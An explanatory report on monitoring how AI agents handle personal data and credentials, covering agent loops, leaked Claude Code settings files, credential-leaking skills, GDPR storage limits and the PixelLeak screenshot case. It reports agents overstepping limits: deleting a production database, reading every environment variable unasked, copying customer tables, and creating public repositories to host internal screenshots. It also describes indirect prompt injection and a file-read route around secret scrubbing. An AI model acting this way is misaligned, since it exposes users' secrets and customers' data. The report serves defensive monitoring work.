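# Monitoring how AI agents handle personal data and credentials

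## What an agent does with data, and what monitoring means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task set by a person, choosing the steps itself. The tools let it read files, query databases, run commands and send messages, so it handles whatever those files and databases hold, including customers' details and passwords to other systems. Monitoring an agent means recording what it does with such data and judging the record against the organisation's rules and the law. A good deal can go wrong before any data leaves the organisation, when an agent leaves a copy somewhere inside it where no copy should be, although most discussion of the risk concerns data that leaves.

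The US standards institute, NIST, defines an AI agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. NIST asked only about agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under a policy, similarly distinguishes agents from chatbots by their side effects on files, commands and memory. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, which appears in its answer, an agent's mistake may be in a folder that nobody opens for a year.

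### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and permissions, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to act outside the model, such as running a command that prints a file. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

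A model's context window is the text available to it at a given step. (Bolin uses the term for the upper limit on that text, counted in tokens, which are fragments of words.) In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the whole of the previous one, because this lets the provider reuse earlier computation. So if a command prints a password in the third step, Codex sends the password to the model again in every later step. Once the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation so far. Part of that list is encrypted, so a person inspecting it on the user's machine can't tell whether it still contains the password.

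Tool output enters an agent's context window without anyone deciding that it should. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), an empirical study of add-on packages for agents, traces many leaks to frameworks that capture whatever a program prints and insert it into the context window. For example, if a programmer has added a line that prints connection details to check that the connection works, the model receives those details when an agent runs the program. There is also little inside the agent to contain such a leak. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents that run on users' own machines, notes that every component runs with the agent's full privileges, which include using stored keys and passwords.

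A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, and a trace is the ordered record of its prompts, tool calls and results. Usage varies, though, and *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "session" for the log of events itself. The post keeps that log strictly separate from the context window. This separation matters because summarising and trimming remove text from the window, and an investigator can recover that text only from a log kept outside it.

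An agent starts each new session with no memory of the previous one, according to Anthropic engineers quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem*. Developers therefore give agents ways to leave notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one of these, a directory of files that persist between sessions and that the model can create, read, change and delete. An agent with such a tool has a regular reason to write down anything its next session will need, which could easily include a password.

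### A support agent and 4,000 customers

Suppose a retailer connects a support agent to its customer database, and a manager asks for a summary of recent refund complaints. The agent checks which tables exist and reads a few rows. It then runs a single statement in SQL, the standard language for databases, to copy 4,000 customer rows into a new table in the same database, where it can sort and count them without altering the original. It queries the new table and drafts the summary. Before finishing, it writes the database password into a plain-text configuration file so that its next session can connect immediately. The manager gets a good summary, but the new table and the configuration file remain in place.

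The table and the file are both stores. A store is any place where data persists after the step that wrote it, such as a table, a file, a log, an agent's memory or a code repository. The table holds personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It would still be personal data without the names if an email address or order number could be linked to someone. The file holds a credential, which is a secret that grants access, such as a password, key or token. The distinction matters after a leak because a company can replace a password much more easily than a customer can change their home address.

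An agent commits a violation when it stores or uses data in a way that the organisation's rules or the law do not permit, even if no one is harmed. The support agent's table may be a violation, depending on those rules. Most organisations with rules on handling data would prohibit the password file.

Storing data means putting it somewhere, while disclosing it means making it available to someone who did not have it. Copying the 4,000 rows discloses nothing by itself, because the rows never leave the database. If an outside provider runs the model, though, the few rows that the agent read at the start did leave it. Storage can also make later disclosure possible. Anyone who can read the folder with the configuration file can now open the database, and the retailer may never learn that they did.

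The copy is also easy to miss, because the rows don't pass through the model. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the agent would make the copy with a `CREATE TABLE AS` statement. According to PostgreSQL's manual page *CREATE TABLE AS*, the server evaluates a query once and fills a new table with the result. The agent gets back only a status line with a row count. Herrera, answering a comment on the database's documentation, showed a one-row copy that returned only "SELECT 1"; for the support agent the line would read "SELECT 4000". A monitor that searches the context window for customers' names will find the few from the opening query but none of the thousands in the copy. The new table also doesn't track later changes in its source, so if the retailer deletes a customer's record next week, that customer remains in the copy.

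The password appears in the trace if the model includes it in the tool call that writes the file. If the model instead requests a command that copies the password from a setting on the machine, the trace shows the command, but the password never enters the context window.

Conventional software has fewer places to monitor than an agent does. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an ordinary application confines a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes, while an agent can leave copies in the conversation, the execution traces, the messages between agents and the visible output.

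### Recording, judging and stopping

Logging records what happened. Monitoring means checking those records, as when a person or program compares the entry for the new table with a rule and raises an alert if the two conflict. Enforcement stops an action. With logging alone, the retailer would have an entry for the new table among many others, but nothing would alert anyone to it. A log also stores data, so one that keeps every tool call in full may well keep the password too.

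Researchers do not use these words consistently. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, treats the observing of behaviour as a category of its own, apart from policy checks on tool traffic, the screening of content and access control. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses "monitor" for something that allows or denies each request. Its monitor has an initial state, a decision function and an update function. The decision function takes the current state μ, a tool t and the arguments of the call, and returns a response r, either Allowed or Denied, together with a new state μ′:

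mdecide μ t args = (r, μ′)

The update function changes the state after the agent's other steps. For example, it can withdraw a tool once the agent has read untrusted text. Since the decision depends on the state, the same request can pass early in a session and fail later. This definition is precise and useful, but it defines enforcement rather than monitoring.

The narrower sense of monitoring is worth keeping because judging an action and stopping it go wrong in different ways. A mistaken alert wastes some of a reviewer's time, whereas a mistaken block leaves the refund complaints unsummarised. Monitoring can also use more information. Enforcement has to happen before the statement runs, when nobody can know whether the agent will delete its working table at the end, but a monitor can check after the session ends. Waiting works less well for the password file, because anyone who can read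 the folder can read the file as soon as the agent writes it.

### Three causes of the same violation

The agent could be the only one at fault for the table and the file. The manager asked for a summary, and the agent made a copy and saved a password because that was a quick way to produce one. Such shortcuts can have much worse results than untidy storage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a production database after encountering mismatched credentials.

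A careless instruction can have the same result. Suppose the manager had added that tomorrow's run should start without anyone having to log in. That is a reasonable request, but it leads almost directly to a saved password.

The third cause is manipulation by hostile text. One of the refund complaints might contain an instruction for the agent to save its login details in a particular file. The agent reads the complaint as part of its work, so the planted instruction enters the same context window as the manager's request. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

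Official definitions make some of these distinctions. The request from NIST separates attacks through adversarial data from the risk that an uncompromised model's own behaviour threatens confidentiality. It has a separate category for deliberately planted backdoors but none for careless instructions. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published guidance on incidents that arise while organisations train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the guidance's central term, "control incident", which requires a significant "uninstructed" action, meaning one that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed. Under this definition, an agent that obeys a planted sentence has followed an instruction. An act can therefore originate with the operator, an adversary, or neither, which matches the three causes fairly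 well.

The line between carelessness and a shortcut is the hard one to draw. The manager wanted the next day's run to start by itself but never mentioned a plain-text file. A test based on what somebody directed doesn't settle whether the agent followed an instruction or departed from one, and two competent reviewers could disagree.

The password is equally exposed in all three cases, so the cause hardly matters for detection, but the repair depends heavily on it. If the agent took a shortcut, the organisation would narrow its permissions or change its standing instructions. If the manager made a careless request, the organisation would talk to the manager. If the cause was an injection, it would have to look for the hostile text and for other sessions that had read it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the trace, especially the text in the context window just before the call.

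### Three older tools

Organisations were watching over sensitive data long before agents existed, and agent monitoring borrows heavily from three kinds of product.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data that is moving somewhere it shouldn't. It inspects email and web traffic at the edge of the network, and it can block copying, printing or screen capture on laptops. Some products also scan stored files. DLP software recognises sensitive data by fixed patterns, exact matches against known records, or fingerprints of documents. It is typically designed to catch an employee who moves data across a boundary, for example by attaching a spreadsheet to an email, but the support agent's copy doesn't cross such a boundary.

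Database activity monitoring records the statements that reach a database and raises an alert when one breaks a policy or departs from the usual pattern. Some products read the network traffic, some the database's memory, and some its transaction logs, which record changes but leave out plain reads. Any of these products could capture the support agent's statement if it covers the connection, but interpreting the statement is harder. These tools work best when an account belongs to a known person, or to an application that sends much the same queries every day. Even before agents, business software sent many users' queries through one shared account, which made it harder to tie a query to a person. Agents also make an application's queries less predictable, because a model writes each query anew from the user's request.

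Endpoint detection and response software continually collects data on what happens on a laptop or server, searches it for suspicious behaviour and alerts an administrator. In effect, it relies on intruders behaving differently from the machine's ordinary user, who opens familiar programs at a human pace. An agent that runs dozens of commands a minute under that user's account may look like an intruder even when it is doing what the user asked. But when the agent saves a password to a file, this looks the same as any permitted program writing a small file.

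All three kinds of product depend on knowing whose action they are looking at. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes how agents make this harder. They act at machine speed, chain tools together and often work under shared or borrowed credentials, so a record may not show what acted or on whose behalf. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report from a May 2026 NIST workshop, which drew more than 400 people, warns that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. This warning rests on practitioners' judgement, not a measured miss rate, though the support agent shows how such a miss could happen. The older software is still useful, and *guardscope* lists Tetragon and Falco, which record process activity in the operating system kernel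 for any kind of program, alongside monitors built for agents.

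## How credentials end up in insecure places

The support agent's password file is clearly insecure because it holds a working password in plain text where other people can read it. Agents also leave credentials in logs, transcripts and the memory of running programs, where security is harder to judge. In any of these places, a credential is stored insecurely if someone who should not have the access it grants can read it while it still works.

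Under this definition, the exposure begins when the copy appears and ends when the last readable copy disappears or the credential stops working, whichever comes first. Often neither happens for years. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reports in *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that 64% of the secrets that leaked in 2022 still work.

The "someone" in the definition may act through a program. Even if a file never leaves a developer's laptop, every program running under that developer's account can read it, and some of those programs may be malicious. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* describes the Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025, which spread through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The worm ran an ordinary secret scanner over its victims' files to find credentials to steal.

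### Three hard cases

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. Developers often supply keys this way because the key need not appear in any project file, and the program's copy disappears when the program ends. But the program can read the variable, and so can an agent working inside it. Microsoft (2026) found this problem in a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that runs in automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, where it reads comments that strangers may have written. Claude Code removed secrets from the environment of any command the agent launched, but it did not restrict the agent's file-reading tool in the same way. With that tool, the agent could open a special Linux file that lists the running program's environment variables, including the workflow's key for Anthropic's service. Anthropic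 blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. Whether an environment variable is a safe place for a key on a given machine therefore depends on what else can read it and who can influence that reader.

If a log kept for a year contains an access token that expires after ten minutes, the token is a risk for ten minutes at most. That risk is negligible if the log's only reader is an administrator who opens it every Monday. If the log streams to a dashboard that the whole company can see, a program could pick up the token and use it within seconds. A reviewer should also check the text near the token. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* describes an add-on for Google Workspace that printed an access token together with its refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. A log containing both remains dangerous for as long as the refresh token works.

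Encrypting a file achieves little if the key is stored in the same folder, because anyone who can read the folder can read both. It helps only if the two become separated, for example when someone publishes the file without the key. Encryption also makes monitoring harder, since a program that searches files for passwords won't find an encrypted one. Encoding a secret protects it even less, because anyone can reverse the encoding without a key. The same study found a secret in the source code of a published add-on, written in Base64, a way of representing data as text.

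### Approved commands saved word for word

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. A developer who is tired of answering can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first such approval creates the file.

A permission rule saved by Claude Code may be a pattern or an exact command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows one of each. The pattern permits `npm test` with any ending and contains nothing sensitive. The exact command is a complete request to GitLab's servers, including a dummy access token. Claude Code saves the full text of an exact command so that it can match it next time, so a real token would be saved in the file too.

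A developer who approves an action probably doesn't think of the click as saving a password. On the site ironPeak, one developer describes glancing at approval prompts for half a second before allowing them, and later finding the settings file, with secrets in it, in a repository (a project folder whose history the program git records). Apiiro, a company that sells security software, reproduced the behaviour with two current models and attributed it to Claude Code rather than to either model. A more careful model could still help by keeping passwords out of the commands it proposes.

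Shells were saving passwords in their command history files long before agents stored them. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* points out that people rarely publish those files. Claude Code's settings file, however, is inside the project folder, which developers often publish.

Claude Code tries to keep the file out of git by adding it to the user's personal ignore list, which stays on one computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro as saying that the list doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that later becomes a repository, or a file that someone has already committed. The list also doesn't affect npm, which builds a package from the project folder and has its own list of exclusions.

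### Counting the leaked settings files

Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, wrote a program that followed the npm registry's feed of changes, downloaded each new or updated package and looked for the settings file. The program checked about 46,500 packages and found 428 settings files. Of these, 33 files in 30 packages contained credentials, including tokens for publishing to npm, GitHub access tokens and tokens that give full control of a Telegram bot.

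Lakera's post doesn't describe any test of whether the credentials worked, although TechTalks calls them "live". Lakera's list includes passwords for test accounts on developers' own machines. So 33 files contained credentials, but it is unclear how many of those granted access to anything. If a credential did work, deleting the file doesn't end the exposure, because published npm packages are permanent. The exposure ends only when the developer replaces the credential.

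Apiiro published a larger count in November 2026. According to iTnews, its search of public GitHub found 104,185 copies of the settings file in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 contained secrets, with 1,379 distinct secrets in total. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Apiiro then added older versions of the file, a second settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved chat transcripts, which brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives the increase as 1,160. Cybernews incorrectly attributes the larger total to the 104,185 files alone.

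About 1.1% of the settings files on GitHub contained a secret, compared with 7.7% of those on npm. Two companies produced these figures using their own methods, and only 33 npm files tested positive, so the figures are not enough to conclude that npm is seven times as dangerous. The gap may come from different standards for what counts as a credential, or from differences between the people who publish in the two places.

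Apiiro did not test the credentials it found either. Menow's *Claude Code* explains that the company classified them by format and context, although one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Pplware's *Claude Code está a expor passwords e chaves secretas no GitHub* reports that GitGuardian later counted more than 31,000 secrets, of which at least 5,000, or roughly one in six, were valid when found. Pplware doesn't explain why this total is so much higher than Apiiro's, so the two counts can't be combined to estimate how many of Apiiro's secrets worked.

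Apiiro also ran two common scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Both missed 215, largely because scanners look for known key formats and a password in a command can be an ordinary word. These figures imply that the tools overlapped on only 300 files, so running both finds 81% of the files, compared with at most 57% for either alone. These percentages assume that Apiiro classified every file correctly, and Apiiro has a commercial interest in showing that common scanners fall short.

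Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes a Hacker News response from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He argued that Claude Code makes git ignore the file when it creates it, so people must have created and committed the exposed copies manually. Apiiro's data fits this explanation poorly. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that the company traced, a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed the file. This doesn't prove that Claude chose to include the file, since a developer may have told it to commit everything. But it suggests that many of these files reached GitHub during ordinary work with the agent, which is the situation the exclusion should cover.

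Cherny said his team planned to prototype basic secret scanning and other ways to catch the problem. He also recommended "auto mode", which removes the need to maintain lists of permitted commands, but he agreed with a reader that the same leak could happen there. Users had reported the problem to Anthropic in August 2025, and a bot closed that report the following January after 60 days without activity. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been there for at least 217 days.

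### Debug output in the context window

A skill is a package of written instructions, usually with programs attached, that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examines how often skills expose credentials. It counts a credential as exposed when a skill reveals it to any recipient, or through any channel, that the skill neither declares nor needs.

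The researchers took a snapshot of 170,226 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022. They first searched the sample for credential-related words, then checked whether the written instructions told the agent to do something with a credential and whether the code passed one to a function that prints, saves or sends data. This left 3,156 candidates.

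They next installed each candidate skill in an isolated container with Claude Code and supplied fake credentials containing a marker unique to that skill. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three times on material containing a hostile instruction, such as a web page with a command to output the key. The researchers recorded network traffic, file writes and printed output. They kept a skill for review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the hostile ones. Three reviewers then read the documentation of the remaining 1,427 skills to separate legitimate uses of a key from leaks.

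The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, and counted 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 83 were malicious and had 337 of the issues, including backdoors and key theft. The other 437 came from negligent developers, and their 1,371 issues fall into four patterns. A skill can appear in more than one row.

| Pattern | Where the credential appears | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
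| Information exposure | Printed output, debug messages, responses from services | 1,007 | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Source code, documentation, configuration files | 249 | 107 |
| Insecure storage | Command-line arguments, process parameters, web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | Shell history, temporary files, caches, git settings | 5 | 5 |

The study defines "insecure storage" much more narrowly than this section's opening definition, which could apply to all four rows. Debug printing is the most common pattern, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 negligent issues. A forgotten print statement that did little harm on the developer's own screen now puts a token into the context window. From there, the token can reach the model's provider, the saved transcript and anyone who can get the agent to repeat it.

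The credentials in the sandbox were fake, so these 1,007 issues are faults that would expose a user's real key when the skill runs, not stolen keys. Hardcoded credentials are different because the developer has already published them, and other developers may have copied the project. After the researchers reported their findings, some owners removed the credentials from their repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

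Artifact leakage is rare in the table, but the exposure can be too brief for a later scan to detect. One skill for packaging Mac applications wrote an unencrypted private signing key to the computer's shared temporary folder. If the file's permissions allowed it, another program on the machine could copy the key before the skill deleted it, then sign software in the developer's name.

Some of the study's conclusions go further than its evidence. It states that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, but it classifies 237 skills as leaking in at most one of three ordinary sandbox runs and leaking when exposed to hostile text. That leaves 283 that leaked repeatedly in ordinary use. The study also reports that 72% of the hardcoded cases came from projects whose commit messages mention an AI assistant, and infers that such assistants spread insecure habits. They may, but without the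 same percentage for skills that have no hardcoded credentials, the figure could simply reflect that most people now write skills with AI assistants.

The 3.1% figure could be too low, because the code analysis stops tracking a secret once the program copies it to another variable. The figure also covers only one marketplace and counts each skill once, however many people installed it, so an organisation can't use it as the chance that its own agents will leak a key.

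### Transcripts, memory files and notes

Coding agents often save transcripts of their sessions, including tool output, so a token that a skill printed briefly can stay on disk for months after the session ends. If the transcript is in the project folder, the next commit may publish it. Some of the additional secrets in Apiiro's wider count came from transcripts that reached GitHub this way.

Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files, handoff notes for the next session, deployment notes, and the file where Microsoft's Copilot records its automatic approvals. The Copilot file suggests that the problem of saving approved commands is not unique to Claude Code.

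Credentials get into transcripts and memory files in different ways. Software automatically records whatever passes through a session in a transcript, so a developer can change that software to remove recognised secrets before saving. For a memory file or deployment note, the model selects what to save, which may include a password. Instructions to the model may reduce this, but checking the finished file is more reliable.

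Some files hold credentials by design. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps the user's login session in a configuration file in the home folder, along with settings for connected tools. It also keeps the five most recent backups of configuration files, so a user who deletes a key from a configuration file may need to check the backups too.

Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, also often contain keys. GitGuardian counted 24,008 unique secrets in exposed MCP configuration files. The files have predictable names and locations, which makes them easy to monitor but also easy for thieves to find.

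### Whole files read for one value

Developers commonly keep a project's settings, including passwords, in a single file, often named `.env`, with one value on each line. An agent that needs one value can easily read the whole file, which brings every password in it into the context window.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes such a case at an unnamed company. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to the outside company that ran the model.

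Later the assistant started working in a fresh copy of the project where the file was missing. It then retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. This time it told the engineer that it had leaked secrets into the session and recommended replacing them. NordLayer reported the incident after finding it with its own monitoring product, and there appears to be no independent account. The mechanism is simple enough to be believable, but a single case chosen by a vendor can't show how often this happens.

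The two episodes have different causes. In the ten sessions, the assistant followed the project's instructions to the file and read more of it than it needed. In the later session, it took the shortcut of collecting every environment variable without being told to. A rule against reading the file would have prevented only the first episode. Anthropic's documentation includes an example rule for Claude Code that denies access to `.env` and everything in a folder of secrets. Here, such a rule would also have blocked the one token the assistant legitimately needed, and the assistant might have turned to the environment variables sooner.

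To notice the problem in the first session's log, a reviewer would have had to compare the one value the task required with everything the tool call returned. The call itself would have looked normal, because the agent opened the configuration file shortly after being told to fetch a token from it. Logging the full output makes the comparison easy but creates another copy of the passwords. Logging only the command and the file's name avoids this, but the reviewer then has to know what else the file contains.

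A reviewer who noticed the problem could also have predicted that it would recur, because it came from a standing instruction in the project. Moving the GitLab token to its own file and pointing the instruction there would probably have prevented the other nine exposures of the production passwords. The company would still have had to replace the passwords, because the first session had already sent them out. Replacing them without changing the instruction would have achieved very little, since the second session would have read the file again and sent out the new ones.

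## When a copy of personal data becomes a violation

The support agent had to read customers' complaints to summarise them. Keeping 4,000 customer rows in a new table needs a separate justification, at least in Europe. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, counts both consulting and storing personal data as "processing", and the controller must be able to justify each. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the retailer, even though the agent made the table without asking anyone.

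The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* lists seven principles, three of which are directly relevant to copies. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation restricts the data to what those purposes require. Storage limitation allows the organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

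The support agent's table probably satisfies purpose limitation. Customers gave the retailer their details so that it could handle orders and refunds, and a summary of refund complaints is close to that purpose. Minimisation is more of a problem. If only 300 of the 4,000 customers had complained recently, the agent had no reason to copy the details of the other 3,700. Ireland's Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* adds that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The agent could have sorted and counted the rows with a database query instead of creating a second table.

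Whether a copy of personal data violates storage limitation can change over time. If an agent copies a table of personal data to draft a summary for a manager, the copy is no longer needed once the manager has the summary. The copy can therefore be lawful when the agent makes it and become a violation an hour later, even though nobody has touched it. A monitor that checks only the agent's actions would miss this violation, because it consists of a failure to delete the copy.

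### A test database that nobody deleted

A Hungarian case from before AI agents shows how regulators treat such a copy. In April 2018, after a server fault, the internet and television provider Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but kept the database. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" told Digi he had accessed data on about 322,000 people and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi then deleted the database and reported the breach.

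The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority objected that Digi had not deleted the database after the repair and found that this failure had directly allowed the breach.

Digi challenged the decision, and the Hungarian court referred two questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court held that storing personal data in a newly created database is "further processing", even if the same company already holds the data in another database. An organisation therefore needs to assess an internal copy separately from the original.

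Further processing isn't automatically unlawful. If its purpose differs from the original one, and neither consent nor a specific law covers it, Article 6(4) of the GDPR tells the controller what to weigh:

- the link between the two purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health
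- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption, or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation*, the Court held that a company may copy customer data into a test database without breaching purpose limitation, subject to the Article 6(4) assessment. The company may not keep the copy for longer than the testing and repairs require.

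The purpose of a copy thus determines how long it may be kept. The retailer may have good reason to keep a customer's order for years and still have to delete the agent's table the same afternoon. Some Digi employees knew about the test database, but an agent can create a table with a single statement, and the retailer can hardly set a deletion date for a table it doesn't know about.

### Contextual integrity

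Purpose limitation relies on the purposes an organisation declares, and organisations have an incentive to declare broad ones. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), depends less on the organisation's wording. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Nissenbaum describes a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist. If the doctor gives the same diagnosis to the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

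Suppose a customer explains in a complaint that she returned a mattress because of a medical condition, so that she can get a refund. If the agent copies the complaint into a table that only the complaints staff can open, little changes for her. If the marketing department can open the table too, the copy could reveal her condition to people she never meant to tell, on terms she never accepted. The rows might be identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to check the table's permissions as well as its contents.

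The theory applies less neatly to storage than to disclosure, because a copy that nobody reads has not gone to anyone. To apply it, a reviewer has to ask who could receive the information from the new store and whether the original terms included an expectation of deletion. The GDPR's time limit on storage covers an unread copy more simply. The two approaches also overlap, because under a recital in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, controllers should consider what people reasonably expect given their relationship with the organisation.

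More people can gain access to personal data even when no agent copies it. Cybernews reports that the credentials Apiiro found on public GitHub included the owner password of a medical-records database. If the password worked, anyone who found it could have read the patients' records.

### The stores that agents create

In *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, Lancaster University professor Navaie argues that personal data accumulates around agents by default. The article describes a hypothetical assistant that runs a home's heating, blinds and car charger. It has no access to cameras or microphones and stores residents' profiles under pseudonyms. It still keeps detailed logs of its instructions and actions, caches prices and forecasts, stores what its tools return, and writes short reflections to improve the following week's run. The smart devices also send usage data to their makers. Because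 the home is hypothetical, the article shows where data can collect but not how much real agents leave behind.

Besides working tables like the support agent's, agents in offices write exports, which are files of query results, such as spreadsheets, that a person or another program needs to open. The database's access controls don't apply to an export, so anyone who obtains the file can read every row. A coding agent that has to reproduce a fault may fill a test database with real customer records because they are the most readily available realistic data. Invented records would often work as well, so using real ones is hard to justify under data minimisation.

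Long-term memory is harder to reconcile with the GDPR. A reviewer can name the purpose of a working table, but an agent often saves a note only because it might be useful some day. That is not a specified purpose, and it gives no point at which the note should be deleted. If the support agent records that a customer prefers evening calls because of her hospital appointments, the note could improve the next conversation, but it also preserves health information that the refund didn't require.

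Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) addresses agent memory in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, the guide's controls on memory are compartmentalisation, sanitisation and strict retention periods. Compartmentalisation serves purpose limitation by keeping notes from refund work out of reach when the same agent works on marketing. Sanitisation would remove the hospital appointments and leave the preference for evening calls. An organisation can't assume that its earlier legal review covers the agent's use of memory. According to Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), adding an agent to an existing process often changes the processing enough that the organisation must reassess its compliance.

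A search index can also hold a copy of personal data, but it is easier to overlook. To let an agent search documents by meaning, software divides them into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The index usually keeps the original passage with the numbers so that the agent can read what it finds. An organisation that indexes its complaints has therefore stored them twice, and a complaint it deletes from the main database remains searchable until someone updates the index.

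Planning logs and reflections can reveal more together than any single entry. One entry in Navaie's example home might record that the assistant lowered the heating at 8:40 because the house was empty. A year of such entries would show when the residents work, sleep and go on holiday. Navaie warns that reflections can build up into long-lived behavioural profiles in this way. Nobody has to decide to create the profile, so people may never consider whether it is necessary.

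Navaie proposes six engineering habits, of which the most useful here is deletion by run. The software attaches the same identifier to every plan, cache, embedding and log from one run, so a single command can delete them all and confirm the deletion. The software keeps a minimal audit trail separately, with its own expiry date. The other five habits are limiting memory to the task, granting short-lived permissions, showing users a readable trace, choosing the least intrusive source of data, and logging only essentials.

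Deletion by run works only for stores that carry the run's identifier. The software around an agent can label its own caches and logs, but a table that the model creates with a database command has no label unless the organisation's software adds one. Deletion by run also would not reach a downloaded spreadsheet or the usage data that a thermostat has already sent to its manufacturer. It is least helpful for long-term memory, which is meant to keep data after the run ends.

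### PixelLeak

On 29 September 2026 Glow, which sells security software for laptops and other endpoints, published *PixelLeak*, a report on a case in which agents made exports that anyone on the internet could open. It describes more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, including screenshots of unreleased features, a billing system and a financial firm's treasury console.

The reported size varies slightly. Glow's text gives "over 300 organizations", while TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, which credits The Register, gives 343. Glow's text also counts more than 900 repositories, but the page's search-engine description gives more than 1,000. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) notes that Glow has not explained how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders took any. Without the method, others cannot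 check the total or tell how many uploads an agent chose to make and how many a developer had set up.

The agents were responding to an ordinary request, in which a developer asks for a change to a screen and before-and-after pictures for the colleagues who will review it. Reviews on GitHub take place on a page called a pull request. A person can add pictures to that page in a web browser, but coding agents work from a command line, which at the time couldn't do this. According to Mynavi News, agents first tried a private repository in the developer's own account, but the upload failed or the reviewers couldn't see the pictures. The agents then created a public repository and linked to the pictures there.

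Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes how Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the model Opus 5, using a version of the puzzle game Minesweeper as the test project. The agent wrote in its reasoning that reviewers had to see the images and that the private repository had to contain only one web page. It concluded that only outside hosting would meet both requirements, so it created a public repository. In the passage Glow quotes, the agent does not consider who else could see the images. It could have asked the developer to attach them in a browser, which would have taken a minute.

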